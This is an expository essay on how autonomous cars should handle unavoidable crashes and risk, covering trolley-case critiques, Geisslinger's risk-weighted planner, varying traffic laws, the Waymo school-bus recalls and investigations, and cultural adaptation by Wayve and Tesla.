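Hübner and White (2018) point out in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that the car will react whether or not anyone has explicitly programmed its response. If a developer adopts Davnall's emergency stop, the car will hit whoever is in front of it and spare whoever is beside it. This policy still determines who gets hurt, though it may well be the best one.

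Nyholm and Smids support the third premise. A human driver has a fraction of a second to decide how to respond to a collision, while engineers, lawyers, officials and the public can take months to decide how a car should respond. Nyholm and Smids argue that if these groups leave the response to chance, they neglect a duty to try to control what happens in traffic. The car can't hand over control to a passenger either, because people take too long to shift their attention to the road. Critics can fairly reply that such rare events deserve only a small share of a developer's effort, but even a simple policy such as braking hard in the lane needs a reason.

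Himmelreich also objects that people disagree deeply about morality, so society needs a political compromise instead of a philosopher's answer. Keeling agrees that the public has to accept the values programmed into the car, but he doesn't think acceptance is enough, since a society could agree on an immoral rule. He adds that laws against murder and theft rest partly on moral arguments and still have broad support. The two positions are compatible, because people can use moral arguments when they negotiate a compromise.

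### What the tram leaves out

Nyholm and Smids accept that developers must plan for unavoidable crashes, but they consider the trolley problem a poor guide. Trolley cases leave out who is responsible for the danger, which matters a great deal in traffic. The outcomes in trolley cases are also certain. In the truck case, the truck's load and the exact slipperiness of the road are unknown. The truck driver might brake half a second before the crash, and the pedestrian might jump clear. Many people who would refuse to kill the pedestrian to save the five passengers might accept a 1% chance of killing him.

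Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law. No real gas is ideal, but the law still shows how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Similarly, a simplified case can show which features of an action matter morally. He imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A self-driving car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to do this, which Keeling thinks demands too much. So it seems to matter whether the car does harm or only allows it. He thinks the same features matter when outcomes are uncertain, because the car still has to value each possible outcome before it can weigh them by their probabilities.

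The truck case shows the limits of this reply. Suppose that killing a pedestrian counts as ten times as bad as letting a passenger die. Swerving is then wrong if it is certain to kill the pedestrian, because that outweighs the deaths of five passengers, but right if the chance of killing him is below 50%. If killing counts as a thousand times as bad, the chance has to be below 0.5%. Anyone who accepts a 1% chance is implicitly using a factor of 500 or less. The intuition that the car may not kill one person to save five only shows that the factor is above 5. Trolley cases can therefore help a developer decide what to count, as Keeling says, but they don't supply the numbers that a planner needs.

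Keeling concedes that the cases also can't serve as a list of instructions for the car. Such a list would need explicit rules, which many learned systems don't have, and accurate information about how many people are in the car's path and how likely each is to survive. He wants engineers and philosophers to use the cases when they design the system, for example when deciding what its training score should penalise.

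### Age, sex and the duty of care

The German government's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan quote the first two in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. These rules make safety for all road users the main purpose of automated driving and allow licensing only if it promises to reduce harm.

For unavoidable accidents, the commission prohibited any distinction based on personal features, such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. This rules out many of the distinctions that the Moral Machine survey asked millions of people to judge. The commission also rejected offsetting victims against one another, although it thought programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable. It held that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't.

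Germany put the ban on using personal characteristics into law in 2021. Under section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, the accident-avoidance system of an autonomous vehicle must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers someone's life, the system may not weight lives by personal characteristics.

The ban makes a car's risk estimates less accurate. An elderly pedestrian is more likely than a young one to die in the same collision, so a car that ignores age will underestimate the danger to the elderly one. But a car that took frailty into account would sometimes steer away from an old person and towards a young one. Nyholm and Smids say it is controversial whether frailty should count at all. German law forbids cars on German roads from considering it, so developers don't have to build cars that guess a stranger's age and health in a fraction of a second.

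Chris Gerdes and his colleagues base their answer on the duty of care drivers already owe to others. They hold that a car facing a collision should not shift the harm onto someone to whom it still owes that duty. In the truck case, the car would brake as hard as it could but not swerve into the pedestrian, who has done nothing to cause the danger. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, similarly concludes that a car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. He argues that this holds even if one should divert the trolley in the standard case. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety contains much the same idea, since it requires a car to avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

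This answer fits existing law and doesn't require the car to count or compare victims. But the car's developer presumably owes a duty of care to the passengers as well, and Keeling mentions that manufacturers may have a special obligation to protect them. Lawlor's condition is also very strict if taken literally, because almost any swerve imposes some risk on somebody. The car would have to let five passengers die rather than expose a pedestrian to a one-in-a-million chance of injury. A workable version has to specify how much risk the car may impose.

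### From victims to risks

A car imposes risk on people whenever it chooses a gap, a speed or a position in its lane, long before a crash becomes unavoidable. Allen Wood, a critic of trolley cases whom Nyholm discusses, argues that the real moral question in many of them is how anyone let the situation arise. When a car faces an unavoidable crash, part of the answer is how it was driving in the seconds before.

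Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore ask who should bear how much risk in every manoeuvre. They cite a European Commission expert group that treats dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk. Their planner works in four steps:

1. It generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user.
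2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops below the top level.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that isn't empty.
4. The car starts to follow the trajectory with the lowest cost, and the planner begins again at the next time step.

Risk means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where the other road users may go, which gives the probability. Harm runs from 0 to 1, and Geisslinger and colleagues fitted it to US crash records as the probability of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's velocity. If road user A collides with road user B, the change for A is:

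$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\,v_{\text{rel}}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are their masses, and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is their relative speed, which depends on their speeds and the angle between their directions of travel. The lighter one's velocity changes more. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 m/s, the cyclist's velocity changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by 0.6 m/s. The harm estimate also includes the area of impact and whether a vehicle body protects the person. It leaves out age, sex and other personal characteristics, as ethics committees require.

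The probability and the harm change from moment to moment along a trajectory. The planner takes the highest product of the two as the risk $R_i$ to person $i$. It then combines four principles into one risk cost:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk to everyone involved. Reducing it reduces the total, as a utilitarian would want.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between two people, so it penalises unequal treatment.
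- $J_M$ depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off.
- $J_R$ is a discount for responsibility. It makes a person's risk count for less if he helped to create the danger.

The weights $w$ determine how much each principle matters. For valid trajectories, the planner adds penalties for discomfort and slow progress to the risk. If no trajectory is valid, it uses risk alone.

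### Passing a cyclist

An invented example shows how the principles work. A car is about to overtake a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. If the overtaking car passes close to the cyclist, it has a 100-in-a-billion chance of hitting her, and the harm would be 0.6. Her risk is the probability multiplied by the harm, or 60 in a billion. If the car moves towards the centre line, the chance of hitting her falls to 20 in a billion and her risk to 12 in a billion.

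But the move raises the chance of hitting the oncoming car from 10 to 60 in a billion. With a harm of 0.3 to each person in the two cars, the risk to both the oncoming driver and the overtaking car's passenger rises from 3 to 18 serious injuries per billion passes. The table uses the same unit and also includes a pass over the centre line.

| Where the car passes | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Own passenger | Average risk | Average difference |
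|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 60 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 38 |
| Close to the centre line | 12 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 4 |
| Over the centre line | 3 | 45 | 45 | 31 | 28 |

A planner that only protects its passenger passes close to the cyclist. The average and equality principles both favour passing close to the centre line. The worst-off principle ranks the three paths equally, because at the same speed the worst possible outcome on each is hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.6, though it would favour a slower pass.

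If a large fleet made a billion such passes, moving from the first path to the second would spare 48 cyclists a serious injury and injure 30 more people in cars. The developer's choice of path would determine how many people in each group got hurt, even though nobody would have picked out the individuals.

A strict enough limit on risk rules out overtaking. If no one may face a risk above 10 in a billion, the car stays behind the cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues use a similar case to illustrate their limit. Under the duty-of-care view, the car would probably also wait, because it owes care to both the cyclist and the oncoming driver.

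With heavier oncoming traffic, the principles conflict. Suppose that passing close to the centre line now puts a risk of 30 on each of the two people in cars, while the other figures for the first two paths stay the same. The average risk on that path rises to 24, compared with 22 for passing close to the cyclist, so a planner that only minimises total risk would choose the close pass. The average difference in risk between people is 12 for the path near the line and 38 for the close pass, so equality still favours the path near the line. With equal weights, the two terms add up to 36 for the path near the line and 60 for the close pass, so the car leaves the cyclist more room.

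Giving weight to equality can also lead the planner to choose a path that makes people worse off. A path that put a risk of 40 on all three people would have an average of 40 and no differences between them. With the same weights, it would score 40 against 60 for the close pass, so the planner would prefer it even though it nearly doubles the total risk. A developer could avoid this by giving equality less weight, but the planner would then do less for a cyclist when protecting her raises the total risk.

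The passenger and the oncoming driver may object that they are taking on danger for someone else's benefit. The responsibility principle is one answer to this objection. Cars bring more danger to the road than bicycles because they are heavy and fast, so Geisslinger and colleagues assign every motorised road user a small share of responsibility, however well they drive. They assign more to people who break traffic rules or who, like the driver behind in a rear-end collision, were better able to prevent the crash. Nyholm reports that the philosophers Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen similarly think people who create a danger may have to bear more of it.

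But a car can't easily tell who deserves this discount. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the difference between a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly and one who is running from an attacker. They keep the discount below 100% so that the planner never ignores anyone completely.

They also say that the planner never gains from endangering a responsible person for its own sake, but their formula doesn't quite guarantee this. It averages the risks in $J_B$ but sums the discounts in $J_R$. With three people involved, a pedestrian with a 50% discount raises the cost by a third of his risk and lowers it by half of his risk. The cost therefore falls as his risk rises, unless the other terms outweigh this effect. Averaging the discounts too would fix the problem.

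### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic, and the researchers designed others to be dangerous. They gave equal weight to all the principles they tested, but left out responsibility because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

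Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison covers the 100 highest for each group. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner, but it exposed others to significantly less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. They still bore more risk than people in vehicles because a collision harms them more.

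The simulated crashes support this less clearly. The ethical planner reduced the harm to other road users as a whole, but the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the mismatch between estimated risk and harm to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The simulation therefore shows that the planner can redistribute the risks it estimates, but is weaker evidence that fewer cyclists would get hurt. In February 2023, TUM (2023), the Munich university where the researchers worked, said they had tested the software only in simulation and planned to try it on a research vehicle called EDGAR.

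Geisslinger and colleagues do not set the final weights or the maximum acceptable risk. They want society to agree on both. They suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication of the maximum risk, though they expect people to demand considerably more safety from a machine. Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks need a similar threshold.

### Risk as the other driver sees it

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, note that other researchers have criticised Geisslinger's planner for taking some ethical principles out of context and for combining principles that can conflict. They themselves object that the planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. Suppose an automated car overtakes a slower car through its driver's blind spot and cuts in. The automated car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and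 rates the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver hasn't seen it coming and has good reason to feel endangered.

They therefore calculate two risks for each pair of road users. The first combines the car's uncertainty about what the other person will do with the harm to the car's occupants. The second combines that person's uncertainty about what the car will do with the harm to that person. An egoistic planner minimises the first risk, an altruistic planner minimises the second, and a collective planner minimises the average of the two. All three are also designed to make progress.

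Tolksdorf and colleagues tested egoistic, collective and altruistic planners in 683 simulated scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put so much risk on its own car. The collective planner had an advantage, since the researchers judged all the planners by the combined risk that it was built to minimise. But the comparison shows that a car can reduce the danger to others by taking on some more risk itself.

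The collective planner isn't always more cautious. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict the car well, but slowed down and took a larger gap behind them when they were less certain what it would do. Tolksdorf and colleagues set these levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of how other people predict an automated car are still at an early stage. As in the Munich simulations, the other vehicles didn't react to the car. On a real road, a car that overestimated how predictable it was could push into a gap when the driver behind wasn't expecting it.

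## How local law changes the target

Geisslinger and colleagues want society to set the limit on how much risk a car may impose. Legislatures already set part of that limit, and it varies from place to place. In Texas, a driver who meets a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing must stop and wait. In Britain, the Highway Code only tells drivers to pass a stationary school bus slowly and carefully. Cars with the same sensors and software therefore need different target values in Austin and London.

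### Rules, standards and duties on companies

Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code allows a driver who has stopped for a school bus to go on only when the bus moves off, its driver signals the car to proceed, or its signals are turned off. These conditions are specific enough for a developer to turn into a formula, as the Munich group did with the German stop sign rule, and a monitor can then check whether the car obeyed.

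Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle that can travel "safely and legally" while nobody is watching the road. "Legally" means with an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. To judge safety, the secretary must consult a statement of principles, which must be designed to make cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The standard also depends on where and when the vehicle will drive, so a car could meet it for motorways but not for village lanes.

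"Careful and competent" is hard for a developer to quantify. In June 2026 the British government published ten draft principles in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The government decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, partly because too few self-driving cars operate in Britain to show whether they meet one. The principles instead describe behaviour, including anticipating hazards, driving predictably and adapting to the weather. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for a machine, while others feared that a higher one would delay the cars and their safety benefits.

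Several of the principles bear directly on how developers build values into a car:

- Cars should follow the Highway Code as well as traffic law, so even the parts of the Code that are only advice would count towards authorisation.
- Cars should not disproportionately raise the risk to any group of road users. A fleet that reduced total injuries but endangered more cyclists could fall short, much as it would under Geisslinger and colleagues' equality principle.
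- If developers use data from human drivers to show that a car is safe, the data should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and follow the rules. By Tesla's count of who stops at stop signs, hardly any of its recorded drivers would qualify there.

A draft UN regulation on automated driving uses nearly the same standard, a "competent and careful human driver". In June the British government expected it to take effect in early 2027, if adopted. It would also require manufacturers to manage safety throughout a vehicle's use and to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The Dutch vehicle authority is developing a more concrete version for automated lane keeping, which defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Countries that use the same phrase may still require different driving, because each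 applies it with its own examiners, traffic rules and data.

Some laws place duties on the company that no trajectory can satisfy. The British Act requires a company to take general responsibility for ensuring that each authorised vehicle continues to pass the test. It also provides for licensed operators, who would have to detect and respond to problems on journeys with nobody in charge. California's rules, in effect since July 1, 2026, are more specific. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that companies must staff an emergency line so that first responders can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area electronically, companies have two minutes to clear their vehicles from it.

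| Form of law | Example | Who turns it into particular actions |
|---|---|---|
| Specific rule | Texas: stay stopped for a school bus while its signals are on | Mostly the legislature |
| Standard | Britain: drive as safely as careful and competent people | The developer, subject to the transport secretary's judgement |
| Duty on the company | California: clear an emergency area within two minutes | The company, through staff and procedures as well as software |

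The British system is not yet operating. The Act's provisions on authorisation were not in force in June 2026. In its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the government planned to have the detailed regulations ready by the second half of 2027.

### An ambulance behind the car

Nearly everyone agrees that a car should let an ambulance through, but Texas law and official British advice differ on how. Section 545.156 of the Texas Transportation Code sets out a fixed sequence of actions, while Rule 219 of the Highway Code leaves more to judgement.

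| | Texas | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| What the driver should do | Yield, move to the right-hand edge clear of any intersection, and stop until the ambulance has passed | Consider the ambulance's route and let it pass, pulling over and stopping if necessary |
| What the car must detect | Siren and lights, where they are coming from, the edge of the road, and intersections | The same, plus the likely route, and any bend, hilltop or narrow stretch where it should avoid stopping |
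| Which other rules it may break | The section names none, though a police officer can direct the driver to do something else | None: drivers should keep complying with traffic signs |

The British advice differs more sharply from German law. Suppose a car is first in the queue at a red light, an ambulance comes up behind it, and there is no room to pull aside. German law requires drivers to clear the way at once for a vehicle with blue lights and a siren, so Manas and Paschke's formal exception lets the car cross the line. Under the British advice, the car stays where it is and the ambulance driver has to find another way past. Cars sold in Britain with the German software unchanged would therefore run red lights in this situation.

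The British advice is meant to keep ordinary drivers out of the path of crossing traffic, even though it delays the patient somewhat. An automated car that can see in every direction might cross more safely than a flustered driver, which is a reason to reconsider the advice for such cars. But the car would have to recognise the siren correctly, since a false detection would send it through a red light unnecessarily.

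A car can follow the Texas sequence exactly and still be in the way. If it stops at the right-hand edge of a street lined with parked cars, a fire engine may not fit past, and there is no driver to ask to back up. The section also doesn't help when a robotaxi drives up after the crew has parked. Because robotaxis had blocked first responders, the state required licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). These duties fall on companies, which suits the problem because a crew facing a stuck vehicle needs somebody who can answer a call and move it.

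### Waymo and the stopped school buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a school bus from a side street while the bus was letting children off. The bus's red lights were flashing, and its stop arm and a second arm on its front bumper were extended. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and continued past its left side. NHTSA described the manoeuvre in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) when it opened investigation PE25013 that October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

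Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

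In October, Waymo's engineers found that its cars could prioritise moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The company updated every affected car between November 5 and 17 with software that corrected this. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Austin's school district had meanwhile documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) shows that the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district counted five violations after Waymo wrote to it on November 5 about software updates, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.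 Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that Austin officials counted at least three incidents after the update was complete.

Another Waymo passed a stopped school bus on January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo, which was empty, approached the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, followed by another vehicle. The NTSB is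 also investigating a case from March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its earlier investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA says most of the incidents it has identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished the update.

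Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after Waymo's software update, so the update didn't end the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while NHTSA's evaluation ran for almost a year after it. Even at a lower rate, most incidents could have fallen in the longer period. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But a citation requires a witness or a camera, so some incidents may have gone uncited.

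### Where the fault lay

Texas law clearly requires drivers to stay stopped while a school bus's signals are on. The fault was in Waymo's own rule, which put keeping out of the bus's way ahead of waiting for children. Keeping out of the way is sensible when a bus is pulling out from a stop. If these priorities were written in a rulebook, the fix would be to swap them.

The software had the wrong priority before August, but as far as Waymo knew, it had not caused this behaviour. It began to matter only when a different part of the system started predicting that waiting cars were in the way. If the duty to wait had ranked higher, those bad predictions would have been harmless. Anyone who tested the cars in July would probably have seen them wait correctly, but a reviewer who could read the priorities might have noticed the problem. The case supports writing priorities down, though it also shows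 that a company can write the wrong ones.

Perception may account for other incidents, and changing a car's priorities doesn't help if it fails to recognise that a bus has its signals on. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports that Waymo said the Atlanta car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign. That is plausible, because the car approached from the right and the stop arm was on the left. But the children and the arm on the front bumper were on the car's side, and a careful driver would have inferred from them that the signals were on.

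There is less evidence that the cars had learned the behaviour from people. Human drivers do pass school buses illegally, as the other five vehicles did on January 12, and a network trained on their driving could learn to do the same. But the Waymo stopped before any of them drove past. Waymo blames the autumn incidents on its new prediction method, and its recall report doesn't say whether that method was a trained network.

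In the January case, a human assistant gave the wrong answer, but Waymo had designed the system so that one wrong answer could send the car past the bus. A safer design would treat the assistant's answer like a language model's advice, which can hold the car back but needs confirmation before the car goes. The car would then wait longer whenever the sensors were wrong and the assistant was right. Six weeks before the January case, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo how it used remote assistance around school buses, what criteria allowed a car to pass one, and whether the cars' approach varied from place to place.

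No single fault explains all the incidents. The autumn cases that Waymo describes happened because bad predictions exposed a bad priority, and the January case happened because the software accepted a human error. NHTSA now wants to find out what caused the other later incidents.

Waymo and the school district disagreed about the target. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, a comparison that matters if the aim is to be safer than people. The school district wanted the cars to obey the law or stay away while children were boarding. The safety engineer Phil Koopman asks, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, whether people outside the company should have a part in deciding when a fleet stands down. Under the district's request, Waymo would have lost some rides for a few hours a day. That seems a modest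 sacrifice when the company didn't yet know whether its fix had worked, but Texas officials had only requested it, not ordered it.

### Permission to break a rule

The Texas school-bus law allows the bus driver to wave a car past, and the ambulance law lets a police officer redirect a car. Neither mentions a remote assistant employed by the car's operator. The assistant in Michigan could tell the car a fact about the bus but couldn't give it permission to pass while the signals were on. A developer needs to distinguish facts from permission in the software, because a car that treats every "go" from a remote assistant as permission will also obey the mistaken ones.

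A legislature can also give permission in advance through a written exception, and a court can in effect give it afterwards. The judge in the reckless-driving case quoted by D'Amato and colleagues excused one driver for one trip to hospital. A developer who writes the same excuse into software applies it to every car every day, and has to trust passengers who say they are bleeding. This is a good reason for developers not to grant themselves exceptions like the one Tesla wrote for its rolling stop.

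Suppose a car is waiting at a red light, with an empty junction ahead, when a lorry skids towards it from behind. Rolling forward over the line breaks the law but may save the passengers' lives, and it makes no sense for the car to wait for permission. Even Stanford HAI's strict position allows this, because the car is avoiding a collision. The case of the double-parked van is different because obeying the law only delays the car, and the developer can ask lawmakers for an exception.

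The British Act leaves room for rule-breaking in emergencies but doesn't specify when it is right. It tolerates a low risk of infractions, and the transport secretary "may" act on one but does not have to. This flexibility suits cases that nobody foresaw, but a developer can't know beforehand whether the government will treat a particular manoeuvre as good judgement or as grounds for suspension.

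### Citations when nobody is driving

Traffic tickets are meant for drivers who will pay them and behave better next time. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of an automated driving system the vehicle's operator under traffic law. Police in Austin issued the school-bus citations to Waymo, Education Week (2026) reports. Reuters put the tickets at $300 each, according to Bot Mutiny. If all 12 citations in the recall report carried that fine, the total was $3,600, too little to affect the decisions of a company with thousands of cars. The recall and the federal investigations put far more pressure on Waymo.

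Since July 2026, officers in California have been able to send the manufacturer a Notice of AV Noncompliance instead of a ticket, Maxwell reports. The company has to pass the notice on to the state's motor vehicle department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer considers the behaviour dangerous and asks for a priority review. The department can then limit the size of the fleet, its speed or where it operates. Such a restriction affects every car that runs the software, and the fault presumably does too.

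Under the British Act, a single infraction would let the transport secretary act against the company responsible for the car. The secretary could issue a compliance notice requiring the company to make similar infractions less likely, or a redress notice requiring it to make up for any loss, damage, inconvenience or "annoyance" to road users. The secretary could also suspend the authorisation or impose a financial penalty, and regulations may base the maximum penalty on the company's turnover.

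These notices and penalties would not apply to that company if an operator's failure to meet its licensing duties "wholly caused" the infraction. If something like the January case happened in Britain, the company behind the software might blame the operator's remote assistant. The government could answer that the software was designed to rely on the assistant's input over the flashing lights, so the operator did not wholly cause the infraction.

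## How driving culture changes the target

Drivers can behave very differently in two cities with the same traffic code. In one, a driver who wants to change lanes signals and waits for a gap, while in the other she edges across until someone lets her in. People call this "driving culture", but the phrase covers three things that matter to a developer for different reasons.

Conventions are the unwritten expectations that road users rely on to coordinate, such as who goes first on a narrow street, or whether a flash of headlights means "after you" or "keep out of my way". An autonomous car has to take them into account to interpret other drivers' actions correctly and to act in ways those drivers can understand.

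Risk tolerance is how much danger and rule-breaking people accept, for example when they speed or drive past someone waiting at a crossing. An autonomous car has to predict this behavior but doesn't have to copy it.

Moral judgements are views about whom a car should protect when it can't protect everyone. They may differ from how the same people drive.

### Motorways in three countries

*Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares recordings of motorway traffic in Germany, China and the United States. German drivers mostly travelled at 54 to 162 km/h, and Chinese and American drivers at up to 90 km/h. About 32% of the Chinese recordings and 29% of the American ones included a lane change.

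They also measured time to collision, how long two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. A car 30 m behind another and closing at 2 m/s has a time to collision of 15 seconds. The most common values were about 12 and 30 seconds in China, and 17 and 35 in the United States, so the Chinese drivers seem to have accepted smaller margins.

Much of this may not be cultural. The slowest third of the Chinese drivers averaged 8 km/h and the slowest third of the Americans 11 km/h. Drivers going this slowly on a motorway were presumably in queues. Lu and colleagues also left traffic rules and road design out of the study. When they put a model trained only on German driving into Chinese traffic, its average speeds came within 0.3 m/s of those of local drivers, which suggests that the surrounding cars largely determined the speed. Its times to collision were typically off by 5.5 seconds,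 so the margins that drivers keep are a better candidate for a cultural difference.

### Adapting a car to a new country

Developers can give each region its own parameters. Lu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to split driving into a part that they assume all drivers share and a set of weights for the local culture. To move the model from Germany to China, they kept the shared part and refitted the weights with 1.33% of the Chinese data. The typical error in time to collision fell from 5.5 to 1.8 seconds. A network trained from scratch on 30% of the Chinese data was off by 8 seconds, but it was a different kind of network, which may explain part of the gap. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) calls for similar flexibility for legal and ethical differences as well as cultural ones. Regional rulebooks provide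 that flexibility for written rules.

Another option is to retrain the whole network with local data added. When Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, it collected 500 hours of American driving over eight weeks, and its system then drove nearly as well as it had in Britain, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The system learned to turn right on red and to merge onto freeways. Training on British, American and German data together improved driving in every region more than local data alone did. Much of what a network learns in one country is therefore useful in another.

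UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reports that Wayve's system drove in Japan on its first day there and doubled its score on an internal metric within a month. EVMagz puts the Japanese share of the data at 1% at that point and 2% after three months, when scores had risen by as much as 275% in Japan. The largest gains in Britain, Germany and the United States were between 150% and 210%. Since scores also rose substantially outside Japan, learning Japanese customs can't explain most of the gain.

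Developers can also use one model everywhere. In 2025, Wayve drove a single model through 90 cities in 90 days without retraining or region-specific code, the company says in *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025). Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of those cities. The total has since passed 500 cities, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in the company. People supervised the drives in the first 90 cities. Completing those drives shows that the car could cope with unfamiliar roads, but not how often a supervisor had to step in or whether local drivers found the car rude.

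A single model used in several countries has to work out which one it is in, unless developers tell it. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested vision-language models on 5,053 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes in six countries, without naming the country. One model got 97% of the American perception questions right but only 16.4% of the Japanese ones. Its score on the Japanese questions rose to 82.4% when it was given the relevant rule. Models could often see Japan's stop sign, an inverted triangle, without connecting it to the right rule.

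Supplying the rule is risky because a rule that didn't match the scene lowered the models' scores. A car with a wrong location setting might apply the wrong country's rules. Ma and colleagues therefore trained the model to answer as it would with the rule available, and its overall score without the rule rose from 57.9% to 75.7%. They trained it on the same six countries, so the result doesn't show how it would do in a seventh. Answering questions is also easier than driving.

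These methods capture rules better than customs. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a policy that adapts to a new city through self-play on its map, with no recordings of local drivers, but acknowledges that a map alone doesn't capture local conventions.

### Tesla in China

Tesla had trouble getting local driving data in China. *Elon Musk's dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that China did not let Tesla take training video out of the country and the US government did not let it train there, so the company used videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet. It also reports that Musk told investors in January 2025 that bus lanes were one of Tesla's biggest challenges in China. Cars may use them only at certain hours, and a driver who enters at the wrong time gets an automatic ticket.

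Tesla released a limited version of its driving-assistance software in China in February 2025. Automotive World's *Reports of Tesla FSD errors light up Chinese social media* describes a blogger who received seven fines in a single drive, for offences that included using cycle lanes, crossing solid lines and going straight on from turning lanes. In a test by the state-owned news outlet Shine, a Tesla committed 34 violations and needed 24 interventions. Cars from the Chinese brands Li Auto and Aito committed 14 violations each and needed 9 and 12 interventions, respectively. Reuters' *Tesla halts driving-assistance software trial in China, pending approval* (2025) reports that Tesla halted a free trial in March while it waited for approval.

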